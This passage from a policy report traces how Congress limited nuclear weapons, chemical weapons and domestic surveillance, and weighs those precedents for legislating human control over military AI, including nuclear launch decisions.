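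The major questions doctrine would not threaten the statute either, since it limits the powers officials may claim under a law and does not strike laws down. The doctrine might matter if a secretary used the duty to claim new power, for example by ordering every AI company to build military controls into its civilian products. A court could reasonably rule that Congress had only told the secretary how to run his own department.

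The courts would tolerate this vagueness, but it would leave the secretary with most of the discretion he has now. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to interpret statutes themselves instead of deferring to agencies, but it gave "appropriate" as an example of a word that leaves an agency flexibility. The secretary could still approve the drone that hunts for tanks within a defined area, and a judge would be very reluctant to rule that the area was too large.

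The word "appropriate" would still impose some limit. In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), the Court held that an agency told to regulate power plants if "appropriate and necessary" could not ignore the cost. By the same reasoning, a secretary who approved a weapon without considering human judgment at all would break the law. The secretary and the president also could not abolish the standard without Congress.

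Congress could set a much tighter limit by making more of the decision itself. It could require a person to select each target or specific group of targets, or limit how long a weapon may search without new instructions, and let the secretary make exceptions only for defense against incoming missiles. The nondelegation doctrine does not require this precision, so members who cannot agree on a number can easily write "appropriate" instead.

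## Congressional control of nuclear weapons

Congress made more of the decisions itself when it first dealt with nuclear weapons. In 1946, a year after the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, it moved the technology from the army to a civilian agency and gave the government ownership of the material needed to make bombs. It later restricted nuclear tests and research on small warheads, but it has never limited the president's power to order a launch.

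### The Atomic Energy Act of 1946

The army built the first bombs through a secret wartime organization, the Manhattan Engineer District. In October 1945 the War Department proposed a bill to create a powerful commission that would take over the work. President Truman supported the bill at first but soon withdrew his support, according to the Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations*, because it gave the military too much power at his expense and made it hard for him to remove the commission's members. Congress instead passed a bill by Senator Brien McMahon of Connecticut, and Truman signed it on August 1, 1946.

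The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* created the Atomic Energy Commission, whose five members needed the Senate's consent. The law reached almost every stage of making a bomb:

- The commission owned every plant that could produce enough plutonium or enriched uranium for a weapon. Small research facilities were the only exception.
- It also owned all such material in the country. Private holders received compensation, and after sixty days they could not keep any without permission.
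- Nobody could make an atomic weapon unless the commission authorized it. The commission itself could make weapons only with the president's consent, which he had to renew every year.
- Nobody could patent an invention that was useful only for atomic weapons or for producing their material.

The army and navy kept an advisory role. Their officers sat on a liaison committee that could object to the commission's decisions, and the secretary of either service could take an objection to the president, whose decision was final.

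Congress also let the president direct the commission "from time to time" to deliver weapons to the armed forces, "for such use as he deems necessary" for national defense. Congress had taken control of the bomb from the army, but the law set no limit on how many weapons the president could hand over to the military or for how long.

### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

The same law created a committee of nine senators and nine representatives to oversee the commission. The committee could write legislation, whereas most joint committees can only study a subject. Every bill on atomic energy had to go through it, and if the House and Senate passed different versions, its members negotiated the compromise. The committee employed about twenty staff at a time when most committees could have only four professionals and six clerks.

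The committee also had an unusual right to information. The commission had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed", and in 1954 Congress placed the same duty on the Pentagon for its work on atomic energy. Senator Stuart Symington had served on the Armed Services Committee for eighteen years without learning how many nuclear weapons the military had or where it kept them. He found out only after he joined the joint committee in 1971.

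From 1951, the Atomic Energy Commission could not share restricted data with another country until the proposal had been before the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy for thirty days. Congress later applied similar rules to power contracts and to some decisions on secrecy. The committee often got its way just by threatening to object. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down the legislative veto, by which one or both houses could cancel an executive decision without passing a law. Congress can still require notice and a waiting period, but to stop a decision it must pass a statute, which the president may veto.

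The committee's members mostly wanted more nuclear technology, and their power did not make them cautious about it. One scholar credited them with the decision to develop the hydrogen bomb. The committee's closeness to the commission and the Pentagon shocked Symington when he joined. He was especially disturbed by the influence of Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the navy's nuclear-powered ship program.

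Pressure from private industry weakened the government's monopoly on nuclear power. By autumn 1952, equipment makers and electric utilities were demanding a larger part in it, according to the *Official History of the USAEC 1950-60*. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* let companies own and operate reactors under license, although the government kept ownership of the fuel for another decade. The Atomic Energy Commission now had to both promote the industry and regulate its safety. Critics called this a conflict of interest, and in 1974 Congress abolished the commission and divided its work between two new agencies.

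The joint committee faced the same criticism. In 1976 the advocacy group Common Cause called it a "huckster for the nuclear power industry". Other committees had already taken over parts of its work, and Congress abolished it in August 1977.

### How the military got the weapons back

Civilian possession of the bombs ended much sooner. When Dwight Eisenhower became president in 1953, the United States had about 1,000 nuclear weapons, and the Atomic Energy Commission held all but a few dozen. When he left in 1961, it had about 18,000, and the military held 90 percent of them. *The Custody Dispute Over the Bomb* (Wellerstein, 2012) found no single decision behind the change.

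Truman began by authorizing the transfer of ninety bomb assemblies, without their nuclear cores, to the military for training in June 1950. In April 1951, during the Korean War, he sent a small number of complete weapons to military custody on Guam without first consulting the Atomic Energy Commission. Its chairman, Gordon Dean, called this the "end of the Commission's civilian responsibility" over part of the reserve, according to *Memorandum from Belk to Bundy, May 15*.

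Eisenhower went much further, first letting the military keep cores to match the assemblies it already had and then approving regular deployments overseas. By 1956 he had agreed that the commission would hand over all its weapons in a defense emergency, even one that military commanders declared on their own. A Pentagon history posted by the Nautilus Institute (2015) dates "final custody" to 1966 and 1967.

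Each step away from civilian custody had a military or technical reason. American commanders wanted weapons ready for immediate use because the Soviet Union had its own bomb. Early bombs had removable cores that civilians could store separately, but later bombs were sealed. Wellerstein adds that engineers could have kept designing bombs with removable cores if civilian custody had still been a priority.

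The 1946 law allowed the president to deliver nuclear weapons to the military, so civilian custody lasted only as long as presidents wanted it. A statute on military AI would have the same weakness if it banned a use but let the president authorize that use whenever he judged it necessary.

### Limits on tests and small warheads

Congress limited nuclear weapons more directly after the Cold War. In 1992 it restricted funding for nuclear tests in an energy spending bill. The law stopped all tests until July 1993, then allowed at most fifteen through September 1996, mainly to check safety improvements. After that it banned testing unless another country tested first. President George H. W. Bush opposed the limits, but the bill also funded a particle accelerator in Texas, his home state, and he signed it in October 1992, a month before an election.

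Bill Clinton, who won that election, extended the pause in 1993 and used none of the fifteen tests. But the permanent ban no longer applies if a foreign state tests after September 1996, and India and Pakistan both did so in May 1998. Since then, whether the United States refrains from testing has depended mainly on presidential policy.

In October 2025, President Trump said he had ordered the Pentagon to resume nuclear weapons testing. About a week later, a House member introduced a bill to require congressional approval first, and the bill went to two committees (Congress Docket's *No Nuclear Testing Without Approval Act* (2025)). An amendment filed in June 2026 (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) sets out an approval process. The president could propose a test only after a foreign test or for a technical need. He would have to notify Congress at least 180 days ahead, and Congress would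 have to pass a resolution approving the test. Congress could therefore block a test by not acting, whereas under present law opponents would probably need enough votes to override a veto.

The second limit was on small warheads. Some weapons designers wanted bombs with yields low enough to use against a bunker or a single military unit, and opponents feared that such weapons would make nuclear war easier to start. In the defense authorization act for fiscal 1994, passed in late 1993, Congress barred the Energy Department from research and development that could lead to production of a new weapon with a yield below five kilotons, about a third that of the Hiroshima bomb. The ban had exceptions, including one for work on the safety and reliability of existing weapons.

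President George W. Bush's administration complained that the ban discouraged useful research, because scientists could not be sure which studies "could lead" to production. Congress repealed it in November 2003 but still required its specific approval before engineers could start developing such a weapon. In 2018 Congress approved a low-yield warhead for submarine missiles, and the navy soon deployed it.

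The research ban lasted ten years because the president could not remove it alone. It ended when a majority in Congress no longer wanted it. Neither limit raised the hardest constitutional question, whether Congress can tell a commander how to fight, because both applied to laboratories and test sites.

Congress now uses similar powers to protect the arsenal from cuts. A recent authorization act requires the military to keep at least 400 intercontinental missiles available indefinitely, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Congress Ups Nuclear Arms Spending, Tightens Oversight*. The Senate committee's version of the 2027 bill would authorize two new kinds of shorter-range nuclear weapon and add $250 million for a sea-launched cruise missile. The administration's regular budget request included no money for that missile, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's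 *Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act (S. 4784)*.

### The president's power to launch

The president alone can order the use of nuclear weapons. He does not need the agreement of Congress or his military advisers, and neither can overrule him. Officers must refuse an illegal order, but the Congressional Research Service expects that doubts about legality would lead to discussion and a changed order more often than to a refusal.

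The nuclear launch system is built for speed. A missile from Russia could arrive in about thirty minutes, and one from a submarine near the coast in about fifteen. Some analysts estimate that a president who wanted to respond before the missiles landed would have less than ten minutes to decide.

No statute clearly gives the president the power to order the use of nuclear weapons. The Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons* traces this power to a 1948 National Security Council policy and says it rests largely on tradition. The Congressional Research Service calls it inherent in the president's role as commander in chief. Congress can change it by law if it rests only on tradition, but may not be able to if it comes from the Constitution.

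The 1946 act doesn't settle who makes the launch decision. Its clause on delivering weapons "for such use" as the president thinks necessary could mean that Congress delegated that decision to him, which would put him in Jackson's first category. But The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* argues that the clause is only about who holds the weapons. This is the better reading, because the sentence authorizes deliveries and does not cover who may order an attack.

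Members of Congress have tried several times to require congressional consent before a nuclear first strike. In 1972, Senator William Fulbright proposed that the president get explicit approval from Congress before using nuclear weapons, except in response to a nuclear attack or launch. The Senate rejected his amendment 68–10. A bill first introduced in 2016 would forbid a first strike unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorized the strike. Supporters reintroduced it in 2025, but it has never become law. Even a 2022 bill that would have required only notice to Congress did not advance past referral to committee (ProPublica's *H.R.8902* (2022)).

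Supporters of congressional control start from Congress's power to raise armies and provide a navy. They reason that if Congress can refuse to build a weapon, it can also build one and set conditions on its use. Mulligan (2017) adds in *Legislation Limiting the President's Power to Use Nuclear Weapons* that the Supreme Court has never struck down a statute for interfering with the president's conduct of military operations. *Little v. Barreme*, the case about the ship seized during hostilities with France, also shows that Congress can limit a naval campaign. However, the statute in that case limited which ships the navy could seize, not which weapons it could use.

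Opponents of congressional control say that the choice of weapon is a battlefield decision. The lawyer Robert Turner compared a ban on using a weapon in the existing arsenal to a law that orders a unit from one hill to another. Presidents also have a strong claim to act in self-defense. In the *Prize Cases*, the Supreme Court upheld Abraham Lincoln's blockade of Southern ports, although Congress had not declared war. But Congress had not forbidden the blockade either, so the case gives little guidance on whether a president may defy a statute.

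Congress's claim to authority is strongest for a nuclear first strike on a country with which the United States is at peace, because such a strike would start a war and the Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war. Congress's claim is weaker if an enemy has already attacked with conventional weapons and the president believes a nuclear strike would save American lives. Courts would probably decline to decide either dispute, and a ruling could hardly come in time to affect the strike.

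In the 1972 debate, Senator Jacob Javits said that Congress can keep a weapon out of the arsenal, but he doubted that it could tell the president how to use one it had already provided. In *Can Congress Limit the President's Power to Launch Nuclear Weapons?* (2017), the Congressional Research Service similarly thought that Congress could likely end production of nuclear weapons through its spending power, but it found limits on existing weapons much harder to judge.

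### AI and the launch decision

Requiring a person to make the launch decision raises fewer constitutional problems than requiring Congress to approve it, because the president keeps the choice. The requirement for a human decision also has support in both parties, and the executive branch has at times supported it.

In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions on nuclear weapons, as the sponsors of a later bill noted in a press release carried by Framingham Source. The word "informing" extends the commitment to the warnings and advice that reach the president before he decides.

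In spring 2023, Senator Edward Markey and Representatives Ted Lieu, Don Beyer and Ken Buck introduced the *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act of 2023*. Buck was the only Republican among the four. The sponsors wanted a law that a future administration could not drop. The bill, which did not pass, would have banned spending federal money to launch a nuclear weapon with an autonomous system that lacked "meaningful human control". According to AGORA's *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), it would also have covered systems that select targets for nuclear weapons.

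In November 2024, Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed in Lima that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The next month, Congress included a related provision in the fiscal 2025 NDAA. Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD's AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024) described the provision as requiring positive human action to carry out the U.S. president's decisions. Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the provision, says in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that it keeps final authorization "firmly under human control".

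The law is weaker than these descriptions suggest. Its text, reprinted in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, declares a policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards", including the principle of "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". The section does not prohibit any system, withhold any money or require a report. A Pentagon official who ignored it would be going against declared US policy, but it is hard to see who could take the official to court.

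The requirement for positive human action also does not cover AI advice to the president. Suppose an AI model combines radar and satellite data and wrongly reports that Russia has launched forty missiles. The president, who has eight minutes to decide, trusts the report and orders a strike, and officers carry out the order by hand. The launch could satisfy the requirement because people carried out every step after the president's decision. The 2022 commitment would at least have required a person to help prepare the warning, although that person might not have caught the error in eight minutes.

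Biden's 2024 AI framework contained a similar but more demanding commitment, which Trump rescinded in June 2026. He could not rescind section 1638 because it is a statute. Arms Control Today reports that a Senate committee has since backed a provision in the 2027 defense bill that would ban outright letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons, but left out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposed ban on AI targeting of nuclear weapons.

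### How far the comparison with frontier AI goes

When Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, the government already controlled nearly everything needed to make nuclear weapons. The Army had built the plants and made the bomb material, so the law mostly moved property from one part of the government to another. The material was also scarce, and producing it took enormous factories that were hard to hide, so Congress could control the weapons by controlling the material.

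Frontier AI, by contrast, has been privately owned from the start. If Congress tried to take ownership of the models, it would owe the companies compensation and would disrupt the many ordinary businesses that use them. It would also struggle to keep possession, since anyone with access to a model's files can copy them, and some capable models are already free to download. Advanced AI chips are more like plutonium because they are scarce and few companies can make them. But chips have far more civilian uses than plutonium did, so a government monopoly would be very costly.

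The 1954 licensing system is a somewhat better comparison, because Congress let companies operate a dangerous technology if they met the government's conditions. But companies needed a license before they could run a reactor, while AI companies had millions of customers before Congress considered licensing them.

The limits on particular activities could carry over to AI more easily. A ban on AI launch decisions would apply to a small number of government systems, and Congress would not need to control the companies that make the models. Limits on many other military uses would be harder to enforce. Other countries can detect a nuclear test with seismometers, but nobody outside the Pentagon could easily tell whether a person or a model picked a target. "Meaningful human control" would also be harder to define than the five-kiloton threshold because it has no unit of measurement.

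Congress could also copy the joint committee's right to information. The Pentagon now has up to thirty days to report that it has waived its review of an autonomous weapon. Requiring it to keep one expert committee "fully and currently informed" would let members ask questions before troops used the weapon. But members could grow close to the AI industry and the military, as the joint committee did with nuclear power, and use their knowledge to promote the technology.

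Javits's distinction between keeping a weapon out of the arsenal and controlling its use is harder to apply to AI. Congress knows when it is paying for a new warhead, but the Pentagon can switch an AI model it already owns from supply reports to targeting without asking Congress for a new weapon. To use its stronger power, that of keeping weapons out of the arsenal, Congress would have to restrict specific functions, for example by refusing to fund the connection of any AI model to a weapon's firing controls. It would have to do this before the military came to depend on that connection.

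## Congressional control of chemical weapons

The United States once held about 30,000 tons of chemical weapons. It now has none, and making one is a federal crime. Congress tightened the law in stages over almost thirty years, beginning with reporting requirements and conditions on spending.

### The 1969 law and Nixon's renunciation

In March 1968 thousands of sheep died near Dugway Proving Ground in Utah, where the Army had been testing the nerve agent VX in the open air. The Heritage Foundation's *Deterring Chemical War*, which favored new chemical weapons, later called the evidence against the Army "shaky", but the deaths alarmed the public. In 1969 the Army planned to send obsolete gas munitions across the country by train and sink them in the Atlantic. That same year, a nerve agent leak on Okinawa injured American personnel. Members of Congress pressed the new president, Richard Nixon,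 for a clear policy.

Congress also acted itself, in a military procurement act that became law on November 19, 1969. Section 409 of that act, Public Law 91-121, survives in the U.S. Code's *Chemical and Biological Warfare Program* (2024). It barred spending money to move lethal chemical agents or any biological agents to or from a military base in the United States, or to test them there in the open air, until the secretary of defense had:

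1. determined that the shipment or test was necessary for national security;
2. given the details to the health secretary, who could have the Surgeon General review the dangers to the public;
3. adopted the precautions that the health officials recommended;
4. notified Congress at least ten days before a shipment or thirty days before a test, and warned the governors of states along the route.

The section also required the Pentagon to report to Congress twice a year on its chemical and biological research spending, and to notify a foreign country before storing such weapons there.

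None of this was an outright ban. If the health officials' recommendations would prevent a test, the president could order it anyway for "overriding considerations of national security", as long as he explained the decision to Congress. He could also suspend the whole section during a declared war or any national emergency, including one he had declared himself. Truman's Korean War emergency declaration was still in force in 1969, so on its face this clause let Nixon suspend the section immediately.

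The executive branch nevertheless treated the law as a real constraint. The *Annual Review of US Chemical Warfare and Biological Research Programs* (1970), an executive branch document, listed section 409 among the restrictions on the program. Congress extended the restrictions to disposal in October 1970, and in January 1971 it refused to fund the shipment of the Okinawa munitions to the United States.

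On November 25, 1969, six days after section 409 became law, President Nixon went further than Congress had. In *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (Nixon, 1969), he promised that the United States would never be the first to use lethal or incapacitating chemical weapons. He also gave up biological weapons entirely and limited research on them to defense.

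The written order behind the speech, the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), kept chemical weapons for retaliation. It also exempted herbicides and riot control agents such as tear gas from the promise about first use, which Nixon had not mentioned in his remarks. American forces were using both in Vietnam.

Nixon's decision, like Biden's 2024 restrictions on AI, was an executive limit that a successor could reverse. The ban on biological weapons became more secure in 1975, when the United States ratified a treaty against them. Securing the limits on chemical weapons in law took much longer.

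### The Geneva Protocol and tear gas

Nixon asked the Senate to approve the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which prohibits the use of chemical and biological weapons in war. A treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present, and the House has no vote. Nixon planned to attach a statement that the protocol did not cover tear gas or herbicides.

Members of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee objected. *Memo for President Geneva Protocol* (1971) warned that herbicides had "raised serious problems on the Hill". The official who wrote it planned to tell the committee that American forces had stopped using herbicides to destroy crops in Vietnam. This did not satisfy the senators, and according to the Office of the Historian, the Senate did not ratify the Geneva Protocol during Nixon's first term.

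The Senate could wait because the Geneva Protocol could not bind the United States without its consent. It consented in December 1974, after President Gerald Ford's administration agreed to renounce most wartime uses of herbicides and riot control agents. Ford ratified the protocol in January 1975 and put the promise into Executive Order 11850 that April.

Under the order, the United States will not be the first to use herbicides in war, except to clear vegetation in and around its bases. It will not be the first to use riot control agents except "in defensive military modes to save lives". The order's examples include controlling rioting prisoners of war, rescuing downed aircrews, and responding to attackers who hide behind civilians. The president must approve any wartime use in advance.

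Without passing a statute or starting a constitutional dispute over command, the Senate had obtained a rule about how troops fight. But the rule was an executive order, so a later president could revoke it alone.

### The fight over binary weapons

A binary weapon holds two less toxic chemicals in separate containers until they mix in flight to form a nerve agent. The military had not produced chemical weapons since 1969, and by the 1980s its old containers were deteriorating. Supporters argued that binary weapons would be safer to store and would push the Soviet Union toward a ban (Los Angeles Times, 1986). Opponents such as Senator Gary Hart wanted to spend the money on protecting troops from chemical attack instead.

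A 1975 law already barred spending on the production of binary weapons unless the president certified that production was "essential to the national interest". President Ronald Reagan was willing to certify this, but he also needed Congress to fund it. In May 1982 the Senate rejected Hart's proposal 49–45, according to Voteview's *97th Congress > Senate > Vote 615* (1982), but the House refused to pay for production.

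The Senate tied twice in 1983 on whether to fund nerve gas weapons. In July, Vice President George H. W. Bush, who could vote only to break a tie, cast the deciding vote for $130 million to build the Bigeye bomb and nerve gas artillery shells. The House had rejected the money a month earlier (The Christian Science Monitor's *Senate backs request for making nerve gas*). In November, Bush broke a second tie, 46–46, to keep the program in the Senate's spending bill (NZPA-Reuter's *Cash for nerve gas*).

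Between the two tie votes, Congress authorized a production line and components but prohibited actual production before October 1985. It also required the Army to permanently disable one usable old shell for each new binary shell or bomb. The House still would not provide the production money, and the final spending act left it out, so the Pentagon could not use the authorization.

Congress reached a compromise in the *Department of Defense Authorization Act, 1986* (1985), which let the binary weapons program go ahead on conditions and ordered the Pentagon to destroy the entire existing stockpile by September 30, 1994. Before spending the year's money on binary weapons, the president had to certify that he had a plan for deploying them and had consulted the NATO allies about it.

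Final assembly of the weapons could not begin before October 1987, and only if no international agreement on such weapons existed by then. The president also had to certify that:

- the security of the United States and its allies required final assembly;
- the weapons would meet the Pentagon's performance and safety standards;
- the plan for destroying the old stockpile was ready.

Assembly then had to wait another sixty days. In peacetime, the military had to store the two chemicals in different states and transport them separately. A separate spending act required NATO to adopt the new weapons as a "force goal", an agreed military target for a member country.

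The NATO condition led to a dispute over which body could act for the alliance. NATO's Defense Planning Committee accepted the goal in May 1986. According to the Heritage Foundation's *U.S. Chemical Weapons Are Needed to Deter Moscow's Poison Arsenal*, critics said approval required a vote of the North Atlantic Assembly. Reagan (1986) certified in July that the committee's decision was enough, a judgment the law left to him even though he was requesting the weapons.

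Opponents in the House tried again two weeks later, voting 210–209 to block purchases until October 1987 (Voteview's *99th Congress > House > Vote 750* (1986)). Reagan made the final certification in October 1987, and production began that December. Production lasted less than three years, because Bush, by then president, agreed with the Soviet Union in June 1990 to stop making chemical weapons.

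Congress delayed production of chemical weapons for more than five years after Reagan first asked for the money. Most of the delay came from the House's refusal to fund it, which required neither the Senate's agreement nor the president's signature. The certification requirements added time and forced the administration to plan for safety, but they could not stop a president who was determined to certify.

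### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Geneva Protocol restricted only the use of chemical weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which the United States signed in 1993, also bans countries from developing, producing or keeping them. According to *Senate Executive Report 104-33*, the convention prohibits using chemical weapons even in retaliation, the only use Nixon had reserved. It also prohibits using riot control agents as a "method of warfare", the report says.

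The Senate consented to ratification of the Chemical Weapons Convention on April 24, 1997, by 74–26, seven votes more than it needed (Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Weapons Convention*). Its resolution (U.S. Senate, 1997) contained 28 conditions that "shall be binding upon the President". Senators had removed five others that could have delayed or prevented ratification, including one that would have made the United States wait for Russia to ratify.

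Many of the surviving conditions resemble the controls Congress puts in defense bills. The president could not pay certain costs under the treaty without a statute, which gave the House a say. The administration had to brief committees at least four times a year on whether other countries were complying. It could not share intelligence with the treaty's inspection body until it had procedures to protect secrets. The director of central intelligence could waive that rule only in writing and for one document or occasion at a time, and could not delegate the decision. By comparison, the Pentagon's waiver for autonomous weapons has no time limit.

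The Senate addressed tear gas again when it approved the treaty. Voteview's *105th Congress > Senate > Vote 51* describes a condition requiring the president to certify that the treaty did not restrict American use of riot control agents in specified circumstances. The condition also forbade the president to alter or eliminate Ford's 1975 executive order, which any president could previously have revoked.

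President Bill Clinton accepted the conditions and ratified the treaty, but said he would carry them out "without prejudice to my Constitutional authorities", according to the Acronym Institute (1997). Presidents often make similar reservations in signing statements, which are written comments on bills they sign. Clinton did not say which conditions, if any, he thought he could disregard. He made the required certifications and submitted at least some of the required reports, including the White House's *Chemical and Biological Weapons Defense* in March 1998.

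### Criminal law and the end of the stockpile

The treaty bound the United States as a country, but Congress had to make its prohibitions enforceable against individuals. The Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act, passed in October 1998, makes it a crime to knowingly develop, produce, possess or use a chemical weapon. The penalty can be life in prison, or death if the crime kills someone. The law also covers Americans abroad.

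The 1998 act let soldiers and officials hold the old weapons until the government destroyed them, but it has no similar exception for using them. A soldier who fired a nerve gas shell on orders would risk prosecution under an ordinary federal statute. That makes the act much stronger than section 409, which only restricted spending. But the Justice Department, which answers to the president, decides whether to prosecute. The president may also refuse an international inspection that he thinks would threaten national security.

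Destroying the stockpile took 29 years longer than Congress had planned. Congress moved its 1994 deadline to 1997, then 1999, then 2004, and eventually to the end of 2023. The United States also missed the Chemical Weapons Convention's deadline of April 2007 and the extended deadline of April 2012.

Congress was partly responsible for the delays. It wanted the work done quickly but also required "maximum protection" for the public and the environment. In 1994 it barred the Pentagon from moving stockpiled munitions across state lines, so each site needed its own way to destroy them. It later ordered the Pentagon to develop alternatives to burning them. Workers in Kentucky destroyed the last munition in the stockpile on July 7, 2023. The 1985 order had stayed in force under seven presidents, probably because Congress kept amending it and paying for the work, and because no later administration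 wanted to keep the weapons.

### Applying the same tools to AI

| Tool | What it did for chemical weapons | How it might work for military AI |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | Told Congress about research spending until it repealed the duty in 1996 | Could reveal new uses, but Congress would still have to act on them |
| Refusal of money | Kept binary production from starting for years | Would need to name a function, since the same model also does office work |
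| Certification | Delayed production and made the president take responsibility | Would do little against a president who wanted the weapon |
| Waiver | Let the president override safety advice or suspend the 1969 rules | Would be safer if each waiver covered one use and a named official had to sign it |
| Treaty conditions | Protected Ford's order on tear gas | Would require a treaty on military AI, which does not exist |
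| Criminal law | Exposed individuals to prosecution for making or using the weapons | Would need a precise definition of the forbidden use |

Criminal law would be the hardest of these tools to adapt, because the same AI model has lawful and potentially unlawful uses. Toxic chemicals pose a similar problem, since factories use chlorine and phosgene to make ordinary products. The treaty bans toxic chemicals unless they are intended for a permitted purpose and the amount suits that purpose. A law on AI could similarly forbid a purpose, such as selecting people to kill without an operator's decision, and leave the model itself legal.

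The purpose of chemicals is easier to check than the purpose of an AI model. A nerve agent factory needs particular ingredients and equipment, and inspectors can visit it and take samples. They would learn much less from inspecting the computers that run an AI model. Prosecutors can also apply a broad ban to conduct that Congress never had in mind. They used the 1998 act against a Pennsylvania woman who had spread irritating chemicals on a romantic rival's car and mailbox. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court read the act narrowly and threw out her conviction.

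The politics of chemical weapons also differ from those of military AI. Chemical weapons had almost no civilian use, so a ban cost industry little. They had some supporters in the Pentagon, but many officers had reason to doubt their usefulness. Troops with masks and protective suits could survive a gas attack, and the wind could carry gas back toward the side that released it. The military also had other weapons for most of the same targets. Even so, half the voting senators supported new production in 1983.

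AI has much stronger support than chemical weapons had, from the Pentagon's leaders and from the companies that sell the models. A House majority that refused to fund AI targeting would face far more opposition than the members who refused to fund nerve gas did. Some commanders would also argue that more Americans would die if the military gave up the technology and an enemy kept it.

For frontier AI, tear gas may be a better comparison than nerve gas, because police use it lawfully within the country and the military wanted to keep it for some purposes in war. The Senate pressed the executive to issue an order that listed the permitted uses and required the president's approval, but never banned tear gas outright. Two decades later, the Senate made that order harder to revoke.

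Congress could do something similar by statute for Directive 3000.09. It could forbid the Pentagon to weaken the 2023 version's requirements for testing and senior review, but let the department make them stricter. Such a law would be easier to pass than a ban, because the Pentagon already follows those rules. But it would preserve the directive's waiver and its undefined standard of "appropriate" human judgment, unless Congress changed them first.

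## Congressional limits on domestic surveillance

Congress wrote most of the law on domestic surveillance after it learned what the Army and the intelligence agencies had done during the Vietnam War. An Army program called CONUS Intel monitored and infiltrated civil rights, antiwar and women's groups. It had about 1,500 agents and kept files on at least 100,000 Americans, according to Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* (2026). Some of its targets sued, but the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 in *Laird v. Tatum* (1972) that the "chill" they felt on their speech was not enough of an injury to bring a case. Victims of secret surveillance still struggle to get into court for similar reasons.

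### The Fourth Amendment and the Keith case

The Fourth Amendment forbids "unreasonable searches and seizures" and requires probable cause for a warrant. In 1967 the Supreme Court held that a wiretap can be a search, but it left open whether a president needs a warrant for wiretaps meant to protect national security.

A bombing case from Michigan partly answered that question. Prosecutors accused a member of the White Panthers, a radical group, of bombing a CIA office in Ann Arbor. Government wiretaps had picked up his calls, and the attorney general had approved them without going to a judge. Judge Damon Keith ordered the government to show the defendant the recordings, and the government fought the order up to the Supreme Court.

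The Court ruled against the government 8–0 in June 1972. Justice Lewis Powell wrote that Fourth Amendment freedoms are not safe if domestic security surveillance takes place "solely within the discretion of the Executive Branch". He limited the ruling to domestic groups and expressed no view on surveillance of foreign powers or their agents. He also suggested that Congress could write special warrant rules for domestic security cases. Congress never did, but six years later it passed a law on the foreign cases that Powell had left open.

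### The Church Committee and the 1978 act

In 1975 and 1976 a Senate committee led by Frank Church of Idaho investigated the intelligence agencies. It found that telegraph companies had been giving the National Security Agency (NSA) copies of millions of international telegrams since 1945. The NSA had also searched its intercepts for the names of more than a thousand Americans, the CIA had opened mail, and the FBI had tried to break up political groups. Church warned in a television interview that the NSA's technology "could be turned around on the American people".

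Congress responded with the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA). To wiretap someone in the United States for foreign intelligence, the government must generally show a special court probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. The judges hear only the government's side, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains. The president may authorize surveillance without a court order for up to a year if the attorney general certifies that it covers only channels used exclusively by foreign powers, or similar sources, and is very unlikely to pick up Americans' communications.

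FISA also declares that it and the criminal wiretap law are the "exclusive means" of conducting electronic surveillance, and it makes unauthorized surveillance by officials a crime. The negotiators who wrote the final bill cited Jackson's steel seizure opinion in their report because they wanted a president who ignored FISA to be in Jackson's third category, acting against the will of Congress. Even after Congress declares war, FISA allows surveillance without a court order for only fifteen days.

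The exclusivity rule applies only to "electronic surveillance" as FISA defines it. The House Intelligence Committee (2023) notes that the technology of the 1970s shaped that definition. The definition covers several ways of intercepting or monitoring communications, but not buying records from a company.

### The Posse Comitatus Act

The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 limits the use of troops as police. It makes it a crime to use the Army "to execute the laws" unless the Constitution or an act of Congress expressly allows it. Congress has since extended the act to the Air Force, Navy, Marine Corps and Space Force. It does not cover National Guard troops under a governor's command or the Coast Guard. The Insurrection Act also lets the president use troops against some kinds of domestic unrest.

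The Posse Comitatus Act only weakly limits the military's analysis of data. Courts usually ask whether soldiers took a direct part in police work, such as making arrests or conducting searches. In September 2025, a federal judge ruled that the Trump administration had violated the act in Los Angeles, where troops set up perimeters and traffic blockades. The government appealed. An analyst at a military base who runs an AI model over records of protesters is less visibly involved in police work than those troops were. Another statute lets the military give civilian police information collected during its normal operations. The act might still apply if the police requested the analysis to find suspects, but there is little case law on that.

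### Total Information Awareness

The closest precedent for AI surveillance by the military is Total Information Awareness, a research program that the Pentagon began in 2002. DARPA, the department's research agency, had set up a new office under John Poindexter, a retired admiral and former national security adviser to Reagan. (A jury had convicted Poindexter over the Iran-Contra affair, in part for lying to Congress, but an appeals court overturned the convictions.) He believed that terrorists preparing an attack would leave traces in ordinary records. The design had roughly four steps:

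1. Experts playing the part of terrorists would plan attacks and list the transactions each plan required, such as renting an apartment or buying chemicals.
2. Software would search for the same patterns in many databases, including financial, travel, medical, housing and communications records.
3. Other software would link the people, places and events it found.
4. Analysts from different agencies would examine the results together on a shared system.

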